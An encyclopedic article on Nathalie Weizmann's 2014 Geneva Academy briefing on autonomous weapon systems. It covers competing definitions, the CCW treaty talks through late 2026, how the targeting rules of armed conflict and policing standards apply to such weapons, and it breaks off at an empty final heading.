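# Nathalie Weizmann on autonomous weapons under international law

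## Nathalie Weizmann and the 2014 briefing

Nathalie Weizmann is a lawyer who specialises in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. In November 2014 the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights published Weizmann's main text on autonomous weapons, "Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law" (Academy Briefing No. 8). Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. No treaty dealt specifically with them in 2014, and none does now, so Weizmann worked from existing rules.

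Weizmann studied science and law at McGill University in Canada, then took a further degree at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. The author page *Nathalie Weizmann* at Just Security, an online forum on law and security where Weizmann is on the board of editors, lists early work in private practice, for human rights organisations and at the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Weizmann then worked as a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), at headquarters and in the field. The work there included autonomous weapons, the rights of detainees and the arms trade, and Weizmann represented the ICRC in the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations.

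By the time the briefing appeared, Weizmann was senior director of the project on counterterrorism and human rights at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute. Weizmann next became Senior Legal Officer at OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. A speaker's biography from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2022) lists the OCHA post, and Just Security still listed it in August 2026.

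The briefing came out of a Geneva Academy project on armed drones and autonomous weapons. *Armed Drones and Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* names a research team of three: Weizmann, Milena Costas Trascasas and Stuart Casey-Maslen. The project had Swiss funding, and in December 2013 the Academy held an expert meeting for it with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Library catalogues credit the briefing to two people, but Weizmann was the main author and Costas Trascasas contributed a part. Weizmann wrote in a personal capacity, so the conclusions are not positions of the ICRC, where Weizmann had worked, or of the UN, where Weizmann works now.

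*Autonomous weapon systems under international law* (Weizmann and Costas Trascasas, 2014) is a 27-page paper that covers when one state may use force against another, what police may do, the rules on targeting in war, the duty to review new weapons, and who is responsible for unlawful harm. Much of the text reports other scholars' arguments, so the views in it are not always Weizmann's own.

Weizmann later wrote a chapter on armed drones, which a human pilots from a distance, and the law of armed conflict. It appeared in *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* (Brill, 2018), a book in which Casey-Maslen also took part. Other contributors wrote the chapters on autonomous weapons. Maya Brehm, rather than Weizmann, wrote the Academy's follow-up on autonomous weapons, Briefing No. 9, which Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Humanitarian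 and Human Rights Law* dates to May 2017.

### Two bodies of law

Most of the briefing depends on the difference between two bodies of law that govern killing. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies only in armed conflict, either between states or, once the fighting is serious enough, between a state and an organised armed group or between such groups. It lets a soldier shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat, but it protects civilians and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. International human rights law protects individuals against the state in peace and in war. Under it, a police officer may kill only as a last resort, to save life. The two overlap in war. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right to life continues in wartime but that IHL then determines which killings are arbitrary.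 A machine that is lawful on a battlefield can therefore be unlawful at a border post in peacetime.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States and organisations have never agreed on one definition of an autonomous weapon system. Weizmann defines it as a weapon system that can select and engage targets without a human override. The US Department of Defense had adopted a wider definition two years earlier, in its Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", including systems that an operator supervises and can override.

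Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used nearly the same wording in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, but he wrote of "lethal autonomous robotics" and emphasised the machine's own choice of a target and of lethal force. Human Rights Watch, in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, classified weapons by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on command, "on the loop" if it fires by itself but the person can override it, and "out of the loop" if it needs no human input. The report used "fully autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for those with so little supervision that the supervisor might as well be absent. The working definition at an expert meeting that the ICRC held in March 2014 classed a weapon as autonomous if it independently performed the "critical functions" of acquiring,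 tracking, selecting and attacking targets, regardless of what else humans did around it.

A gun that guards a base against rockets and mortar shells might detect an object by radar, use software to classify it as a threat, and fire. A soldier at a console can press a button to stop it. The Phalanx, which the US Navy began putting on its ships around 1980, works much like this in its automatic mode.

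Under the Pentagon's definition the gun is an autonomous weapon, because once switched on it can fire without further human action. The 2012 directive exempts such guns from its special high-level approval when they defend crewed ships or bases and do not select people as targets. The gun also meets the ICRC's working definition, since it performs all the critical functions itself. It is less clear whether it meets Heyns's definition. The gun selects and engages targets without a human, but those targets are mortar shells, and Heyns was concerned with lethal force. The same gun would clearly meet his definition if it were aimed at people approaching a fence. Human Rights Watch would place the soldier "on the loop", and would call the gun fully autonomous only if the soldier had no real chance to intervene.

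Read literally, the briefing's definition excludes the gun. There is an override, and the soldier has a hand near it.

This exclusion is large because it covers the supervised defensive systems that armed forces already had in service. The words "without a human override" also leave open how effective the override has to be. A shell may be in the air for well under a minute, and the soldier has to notice the engagement, question it, and act before the gun fires. If the screen shows only a symbol marked "threat", the soldier has little basis for questioning it. A button that nobody could press in time, or would have any reason to press, still counts as an override under this wording. And if an enemy jams the link between console and gun, a weapon that was outside the definition may fall within it, with no change to its software.

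The phrase "without further intervention" instead defines autonomy by who normally makes the decision. By that test, the supervised gun is autonomous and the supervisor is a safeguard, to be judged by how well it works. This seems the better way to divide the subject. It also matters for reading the briefing, because Weizmann's doubts about whether software can tell a civilian from a fighter apply just as much to a supervised gun whenever the supervisor lets it fire.

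### The case for and against in 2014

The briefing lists advantages and dangers of autonomous weapons that others had already raised. Heyns had presented many of these arguments to the Human Rights Council the year before. Machines react faster than people and keep soldiers out of danger. A weapon that needs no operator can also keep working after an enemy cuts communications, unlike a remotely piloted drone. Heyns also granted that a robot would not kill out of revenge, panic or fear, and would not rape.

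Heyns weighed this against qualities machines lack, such as common sense, an understanding of what people intend, and compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing when the law would permit it. Other dangers would remain even if the weapons followed every targeting rule perfectly, which is one reason some people want a ban regardless of what engineers achieve. A state that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and a ruler could turn machines on a population that human troops would refuse to shoot. The weapons could also spread to armed groups, or an enemy could hack them.

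### The treaty talks, 2014 to 2026

In May 2014, six months before the briefing appeared, states held their first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See asked for a ban. Many more governments said that humans should keep control over decisions to kill, but they did not agree on what control meant. The United States kept to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its 2012 directive, and Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of possible benefits.

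The talks have moved slowly since. In December 2016, the treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2017). In 2023, they told the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) repeated this wording, which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it from session to session.

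The December 2025 *Rolling text* of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally defines such systems as combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Like the Pentagon and Heyns, the group used intervention as its test, whereas Weizmann had used override. The guard gun would probably meet the group's definition, at least if it fires at people.

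Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from it, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026) of its chair's remarks to a preparatory committee.

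The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next. It met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ran over into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026), seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such negotiations under way by the end of 2026. The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

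The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. Early in the week, a clear majority supported the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, somebody had offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", which would have restored the verbs used in 2023. Overnight on Friday, the supporters gave up "protocol" for "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

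The remaining mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with work to run until 2028. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, because the group may now draft the instrument itself and not just elements of one. In UN practice, "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. The General Assembly used the word in 2019 to start work on a convention against cybercrime, which it adopted five years later. The weaker word is "instrument", which could mean a treaty or a political declaration. States have put off that choice, and because the group works by consensus, any one of them can block it later.

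Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. The evidence points to Russia on the word "negotiate", and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. More states resisted a binding result. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States and Israel alongside Russia, and the Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban.

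Close to a hundred states were on the other side. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count at the midpoint of the conference, and Swissinfo's "nearly 100" agrees with it. This count is broader than September's count of about 70 states, which had said they would negotiate on the basis of one particular draft, because it can include states that want a treaty but dislike that draft.

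Officials and campaigners disagreed about the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Løvold concluded that states serious about the matter will have to go elsewhere. The obvious place is the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023, 152 states backed a first resolution on autonomous weapons there. A treaty from the General Assembly could come sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined, and Russia and the United States could stay out.

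Until 2028 at the earliest, a commander who wants to use an autonomous weapon faces the same general rules that Weizmann set out in 2014. Those rules are now under more pressure. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

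## Whether a machine can follow the targeting rules of war

The targeting rules of IHL bind people, and a weapon can neither obey nor break them. The practical question is therefore what a weapon would have to be able to do before a commander could lawfully launch it. Weizmann addresses this in section C of the briefing, under the three main rules on attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions.

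Human Rights Watch had argued in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians, and that states should ban them. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, replied in *Out of the Loop* that this confused the legality of a weapon with the legality of its use. IHL outlaws a weapon as indiscriminate if nobody could aim it at a lawful target in any of the circumstances it is intended for, or if nobody could control its effects, as with a contagious disease. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping lanes.

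Schmitt and Thurnher are right about the law, and their argument is stricter than it first looks. They accept that a system designed to attack people in cities is illegal from the start if it cannot tell civilians from fighters. A system without that ability can be used only within a set area and, arguably, for a set period, since few places stay empty of civilians for long.

### Distinction

Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, a hotel by its use while troops sleep there, and a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are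 about to cross it.

Recognising a tank is a task for a camera and an image classifier. To judge whether the hotel or the bridge is a target, a machine would have to recognise how the enemy is using it or intends to use it, and whether destroying it would still bring a military advantage. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper that cites the briefing, explains the difference using "target profiles", the stored patterns of shape, heat, sound or speed that trigger a strike. An enemy submarine's profile is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but the profile of a utility truck that soldiers have taken over also matches the trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

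An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The same presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. A machine would therefore have to measure its own uncertainty and hold its fire when that uncertainty exceeded some limit. Schmitt and Thurnher put the limit where a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and sketch how software might apply it. A figure the size of a child would lower the probability that the target is a combatant, and a figure firing a weapon would raise it. An officer could set the limit before launch and allow more doubt on an active front than in a quiet area. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that this would be very hard to build. Another difficulty is that a classifier's score reflects how closely an image resembles its training examples, yet it can be high for something quite unlike any of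 them.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance with three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly. It must also be designed to help one side at the other's expense. The guidance is not binding, and lawyers contest the criteria. For instance, critics find the test of direct harm too generous because someone who assembles roadside bombs in a workshop generally keeps civilian protection under it.

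To apply the criteria, a machine would have to recognise an act's likely effect, how directly the act causes it, and the act's purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them is still protected, while one who is supplying the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, even though the two may look identical from the air.

Schmitt and Thurnher thought such worries were exaggerated. Sensors can measure an object's size, speed and material, intercept its communications and watch it for long periods. People also make mistakes that instruments do not. In 1988 the computers on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. This is good evidence that people misread instruments under stress, but weaker evidence about the theft, because a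 machine can measure altitude, while a thief's purpose has to be inferred.

The law protects people who are hors de combat, or out of the fight, even if they are enemy soldiers. A machine would have to recognise surrender, unconsciousness and disabling wounds, any of which can begin seconds before a strike. States have no legally agreed sign of surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may also produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire.

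Someone would have to program how an autonomous weapon responds to a white flag. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) treats agreement on how to interpret such rules as a condition of using these weapons lawfully. Weizmann reports Sassòli's argument that programming could force states to settle on criteria they have so far left vague. Programming could have that effect, but a state might equally choose its own interpretation and keep the code secret.

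### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The assessment is made before the attack, so a strike does not become unlawful merely because it kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen.

Weizmann treats estimating civilian harm as a separate task, one that is partly technical and that software might do. The US military uses its collateral damage estimate methodology, which calculates an expected number of civilian casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the attack tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that programmers could build something similar into a weapon.

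A commander currently judges separately whether that number is excessive, and the answer depends on the state of the war. A strike on a command post that would kill five civilians brings a greater advantage early in a conflict than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat.

Schmitt and Thurnher propose getting round this by having a person set the maximum number of civilian casualties acceptable in a strike on a tank. The weapon attacks only if its software expects no more than that number. The software can update its estimate as people move about, but the limit rests on a person's judgement, made before launch, of a tank's value in the battle at that time. They suggest that a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander could set the limit very low or adjust it by radio, and future software might raise it automatically for a group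 of tanks or for one driving towards the front.

Human Rights Watch objected that no program could duplicate the human judgement involved. Sassòli denies that targeting decisions involve any subjective value judgement that a machine could not make. But he also holds that the weapon would need constant updates on military advantage, both to apply proportionality and to know what counts as a military objective. Supporters value these weapons partly because they keep working when an enemy jams communications, but jamming would also block the updates.

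Even Schmitt and Thurnher thought it unlikely that machines would soon make robust assessments of military advantage by themselves, and expected humans to keep making the proportionality decision for the immediate future. Weizmann concludes that if only a human can make that decision, and no human takes part after launch, the human must make it before launch, and it must stay valid for as long as the weapon is deployed.

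The ICRC reached the same conclusion in 2025. It said the commander must assess every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. The assessment includes indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's critical infrastructure. The commander can weigh the combined military gains from several strikes against the harm only if the strikes belong to one operation, as when several loitering weapons attack the radars of a single air-defence system.

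### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must call off or pause an attack if it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive for the advantage gained. They must warn civilians whom an attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. When several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

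The duties to verify, to choose suitable weapons and to refrain fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which Weizmann takes to mean human beings. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

Weizmann argues that a commander cannot claim that checking the target again was not feasible because the weapon had no means of doing it, since the choice of weapon is itself one of the precautions. The ICRC agrees that judging what was feasible includes considering what the attacker could have done with a different weapon. If a slower or piloted weapon would have left time for a warning or a second look, the attacker may have to use that one.

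Defenders of autonomous weapons accept this too. Schmitt and Thurnher write that using such a weapon is lawful only if it achieves something that readily available systems less harmful to civilians could not. They admit that the comparison also takes into account risk to a human pilot and a lower chance of success, which gives a commander who wants to protect pilots considerable discretion.

The rule can also favour machines. "Only human beings can be inhuman," Sassòli writes, and a robot has no survival instinct. A frightened soldier may shoot first to avoid being killed, whereas a robot can wait until it has established that the target is lawful. Some precautions may therefore be feasible only with a machine, and Sassòli concludes that lawyers will have to redefine feasibility for these weapons. The argument is strong when a few more seconds would reveal something the software can recognise,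 such as a weapon firing, but waiting may reveal nothing when the target's status depends on somebody's intentions.

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall. That duty lasts until the strike, so the ICRC does not consider instructions given in advance sufficient.

### The same weapon in a desert and in a town

In this invented example, a drone can circle for two hours inside a defined area. It searches for vehicles that match a stored profile and dives at the first match. It has no radio link after launch.

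The commander first sends the weapon over a hundred square kilometres of desert, where two days of surveillance have shown a company of enemy tanks but no road or other people. The weapon's target profile is the shape and heat pattern of one model of tank. At launch, the attack satisfies every rule because the tanks are military objectives by nature, there is no expected civilian harm to weigh, and the surveillance has verified the target. Mediocre software would make little legal difference, because a mistake would probably hit a rock or another army vehicle.

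Fifty minutes later, two herders drive up to the tanks and the drone attacks. If the commander had no reason to expect them, the launch was still lawful. A commander who had left the drone circling for two weeks could hardly claim to have had no reason to expect civilians.

A tank crew might climb out and surrender, and a drone searching for tanks might dive at theirs anyway. Lawyers could argue about whether this is an attack on the tank or on the crew. Schmitt and Thurnher's desert scenario has no civilians, but the protection of people who surrender still applies there.

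In the town, the target is a white pickup that has been moving a mortar all morning. At ten o'clock, that use makes it a military objective, and destroying it would bring a clear advantage. Launching the weapon would still violate the rule of distinction, because the weapon's target profile matches every other white pickup in the area. The ICRC describes a very similar attack as indiscriminate.

Suppose better software can identify this one pickup by its dents and number plate. At 10:15 the fighters unload the mortar and return the pickup to its owner, which makes it a civilian object again. The drone recognises the pickup correctly and attacks it, so the failure of distinction now lies in judging the target's legal status.

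If the fighters keep the pickup, a bakery opens at 10:20 and thirty people queue beside the vehicle, where the commander had expected one or two bystanders. A drone that could count people and had a limit on bystanders might hold off, so software could prevent this breach of proportionality. It could not prevent a breach caused by a drop in the target's military value, for instance if a ceasefire in the town had just made the mortar unimportant. At 10:25 the driver gets out, lays down a rifle and raises both hands. The driver is now hors de combat and must not be attacked, but the drone looks only for vehicles and would not recognize the surrender.

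Meanwhile a patrol has radioed to report the queue. The commander has a duty to suspend the attack but cannot do so. The commander had already breached the rule on precautions at ten o'clock, by choosing this drone when a piloted one was available. Most of the later events were also foreseeable in a town on a working morning, so the commander also breached the other rules at launch.

Another invented example shows why the setting matters so much, even for distinction alone. Suppose the software correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. In an empty desert with ten military trucks, it flags nine or ten of them and endangers no civilian trucks. In a town with the same ten military trucks and 200 civilian ones, the same software also flags about ten civilian trucks, so roughly half of its targets are civilian.

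### What armies use now

Weizmann thought that autonomous weapons might be able to follow the targeting rules in static, uncluttered settings, but doubted that they could in dynamic, populated ones. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had yet passed the design stage. There is more practical experience today, though how much depends on which systems one counts as autonomous.

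Some systems select their own targets, at least in certain modes. The ICRC lists mines, sensor-fused munitions, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike), ships' close-in guns and the active protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. A missile that locks onto a target its pilot has chosen is not in this category, and neither is software that recommends targets to an officer, since the officer decides. If the officer approves each recommendation in a few seconds without checking it, the software differs little in practice from a system that selects its own targets, but the officer still has the legal duty to verify each target.

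Most current use stays within the limits Weizmann describes. The ICRC says armies generally use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. In a revised edition of the paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC warns that armies are loosening the constraints on where they use such weapons and against what.

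The reported cases beyond that line are harder to judge. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that the Turkish-made Kargu-2, deployed against forces in Libya, could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", as quoted in the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025). This describes what the weapon's programming allowed, but does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and struck anyone without an operator. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked deep inside Russia with drones that reportedly used machine learning to identify and strike targets from preprogrammed instructions. The main targets were bombers parked on air bases, which are stationary and are military objectives by nature. Asia Times reports growing use of armed ground robots at the front in Ukraine, but these are autonomous weapons only if they also select their targets.

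Armies publish little about how accurately their systems recognise targets in combat, so outsiders cannot tell how far the technology has moved Weizmann's line. It has surely moved somewhat, because software now interprets images and speech far better than it did in 2014, which weakens any argument that rests on what machines cannot understand. But laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to performance at the front, where darkness, weather, jamming and decoys degrade sensor data. Even accurate recognition is not always enough, since the drone in the invented town recognised the right pickup and still struck a civilian object.

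The distinction between static and dynamic settings could be more precise. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles works in a very dynamic setting, yet it is among the least controversial autonomous weapons because an incoming missile will still be a military objective when the shells reach it. The ICRC says users should send autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. This test distinguishes the tank from the pickup better than the word "static" does.

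### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC has called for new binding rules since 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict targets to military objectives by nature and limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it may strike. Users could deploy these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and would have to be able, as far as feasible, to supervise them and switch them off in time. A weapon that did not allow this would need to destroy or disable itself.

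These proposals go further than Weizmann's reading of existing law. A drone that could reliably follow one pickup on an empty road, with a mortar visible in the back, might comply with every current rule, but the ICRC's limits would still forbid the strike. The argument for the ban on targeting people is also partly about risk. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such use would not pose a significant risk of violations. That is a weaker claim than saying lawful use is impossible, and Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that existing law already forbids the unlawful uses.

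The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that landmines show where this can lead. A mine that explodes when somebody steps on it is a crude autonomous weapon. States agreed on restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, which included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. In 1997 most of them banned mines triggered by people instead of restricting them, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC wants the same division for autonomous weapons before armies field anti-personnel ones.

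States have not gone that far. The December 2025 draft in the CCW talks still limited targets to military objectives by nature, but the July 2026 version dropped that limit and did not ban targeting people. In August the ICRC asked for both the limit and the ban, while urging states to start negotiations on the existing text.

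## Policing, human rights and force on foreign territory

The CCW talks concern armed conflict, so a treaty from them could ban machines that target people in war and still leave police free to use them. Weizmann's briefing also covers police work, because states might want autonomous weapons for it. Its examples are crowd control, guarding the perimeter of a prison or a pipeline, and action against poachers or hostage-takers. Few people had written about this in 2014. Human Rights Watch had published *Shaking the Foundations*, which the briefing cites, only that May, and presented it as the first detailed study of these weapons in law enforcement (Human Rights Watch 2014).

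### What police may do

Outside armed conflict, the right to life governs killing by the state. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids arbitrary killing but does not list the killings it allows. More detailed rules for police are in a 1979 UN code of conduct and the UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Neither is a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

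Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, so they should capture a suspect rather than kill them. They may fire at a person only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger or prevent that person's escape. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

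In war, being an enemy combatant is generally enough to make someone a lawful target. A police officer's reason for using force must be based on what the particular person is doing at that moment. Programmers can store the shape of a tank as a target profile, but writing a profile for an imminent threat is much harder.

Most of the briefing's examples would fail this standard if the weapon used lethal force, however good its software. A gun guarding a pipeline protects property, and shooting people to protect property is unlawful unless the sabotage would endanger lives. A poacher who has killed a rhinoceros has not yet threatened a person. Guards may fire at an escaping prisoner only if that prisoner poses the same grave danger to life, so a gun that fired at anyone on the fence would also kill prisoners who pose no such danger. The example of the hostage-taker is harder to judge. A machine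 also has fewer lawful grounds for firing than an officer, because it has no life to defend.

National law can be looser than the international standards. US courts ask whether police force was "objectively reasonable", a test that *Raising the Standard for Using Force* (Sutton, 2026) traces to the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. Heyns's 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* urged a concerted effort to bring domestic police laws into line with the international standards. Until that happens, a police force could obey its own country's law on armed robots and still breach the Basic Principles.

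### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

Force is necessary only if there is a real threat, and a person or machine has to judge whether there is one. Human Rights Watch accepted that a machine, like an officer, can take account of a visible weapon, but doubted that it could read tone of voice, facial expression or body language, whose meaning changes with context. Weizmann also takes from this study the point that people may behave differently in front of a robot and seem threatening without meaning to. Someone who doesn't understand what the robot requires them to do might run, or reach for identity papers. Human Rights Watch cited no experiments on this, but it is plausible, and a police force could test it before deployment. Armed officers also frighten people, but a good officer notices the fear and allows for it.

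Weizmann reports Sassòli's view that a lethal robot used outside armed conflict would have to be able to arrest people. A drone that can only shoot or fly away cannot capture anyone, although capture takes legal priority over lethal force. A state could reply that officers nearby would make the arrest, but those officers could then also decide whether to fire.

Police try to talk to people before arresting them. In 2014 Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a robot that could talk somebody out of violence, and its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) repeats that judgement. As a claim about conversation, it looks much weaker now that software talks fluently. But a man holding a hostage might not trust a machine's promises, and somebody with authority would have to guarantee them.

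Proportionality means something different in policing than in war, where it does not take the enemy soldier's life into account. Police must match their force to the threat a person poses, and that person's life and health count. On bystanders, the briefing relies on a 2010 report by Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as special rapporteur, which is excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Alston wrote that if a drone strike outside armed conflict kills anyone other than the target, that death is an arbitrary deprivation of life. On that view, the casualty limit that Schmitt and Thurnher would let a commander set in advance would have to be zero.

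The grounds for shooting must also still exist when the shot is fired. If an attacker drops his knife, they disappear. For war, Weizmann left open the possibility that a human could make the decision before launch, provided it stayed valid. That hardly works for police, because nobody can judge hours ahead whether a threat will be imminent. A hostage siege comes closest to an exception. A commander who has established that a man is about to kill hostages might let a machine choose the moment to fire, because it reacts faster than a marksman. The commander would still need to be able to stop the machine if the man gave up.

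Precaution means planning an operation so that police are less likely to have to kill anyone. Under the United Nations principles, officers must identify themselves and give a warning in time for people to heed it, unless this would put someone at risk or be pointless. They must also get medical help to the injured as soon as possible. A machine could play a warning and call an ambulance, but it would also have to detect when somebody is deaf or trying to comply.

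A state can violate the right to life even when its decision to use force was lawful. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas, but found that Russia had violated the hostages' right to life by planning the rescue badly and failing to investigate properly.

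### Investigating a death

When police kill someone, the state must investigate. The Basic Principles require a prompt report and an effective review, and the victim's family must have access to an independent process, including a court. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, has said that failing to investigate can itself be a breach.

The briefing suggests that recording devices on autonomous weapons could help, and they probably could, since video and a timed log of commands would give investigators more than an officer's memory of a few seconds. But investigators could not tell from a log entry such as "threat, 93%" how the software arrived at the number, and the police force under investigation may hold the recordings. Constant recording also has a drawback at demonstrations. Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's special rapporteur on peaceful assembly,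 warned in 2016 that filming people can deter them from protesting, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Tear gas and electric shocks

A police force could avoid the strict rule on firearms by arming its robot with tear gas or an electric-shock device. The law of war is stricter on tear gas than the law on policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for riot control, so police might lawfully use a drone to drop it on a demonstration even though no army may do so in battle.

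There is a serious argument for police robots with non-lethal weapons. Under the United Nations principles, governments should develop non-lethal incapacitating weapons so that officers rely less on lethal ones. A robot with a shock device could approach an armed man whom an officer might have to shoot in self-defence.

The remaining rules still apply, because the duties to try non-violent means first and to keep force proportionate cover all force. Police who disperse an unlawful but peaceful crowd must avoid force or, if they cannot, use as little as possible. A machine would therefore still have to tell pushing from assault. Heyns told the UN General Assembly in 2014 that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to assess whether the force is excessive, although rubber bullets, tear gas and water cannon have all killed people, as Common Dreams (2014) reported. *Key areas for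 debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), by the British campaign group Article 36, also extends the concern about these weapons to incapacitation and injury.

The argument against lethal police robots also applies, less strongly, to robots that use shocks or gas. People usually survive a mistaken shock, so a state can defend a higher error rate than it could with bullets. Critics will find it hardest to rule out a shock device that one guard supervises at one prison fence. Gas over a crowd is much easier to oppose, because it also affects people who have done nothing wrong.

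### The question since 2014

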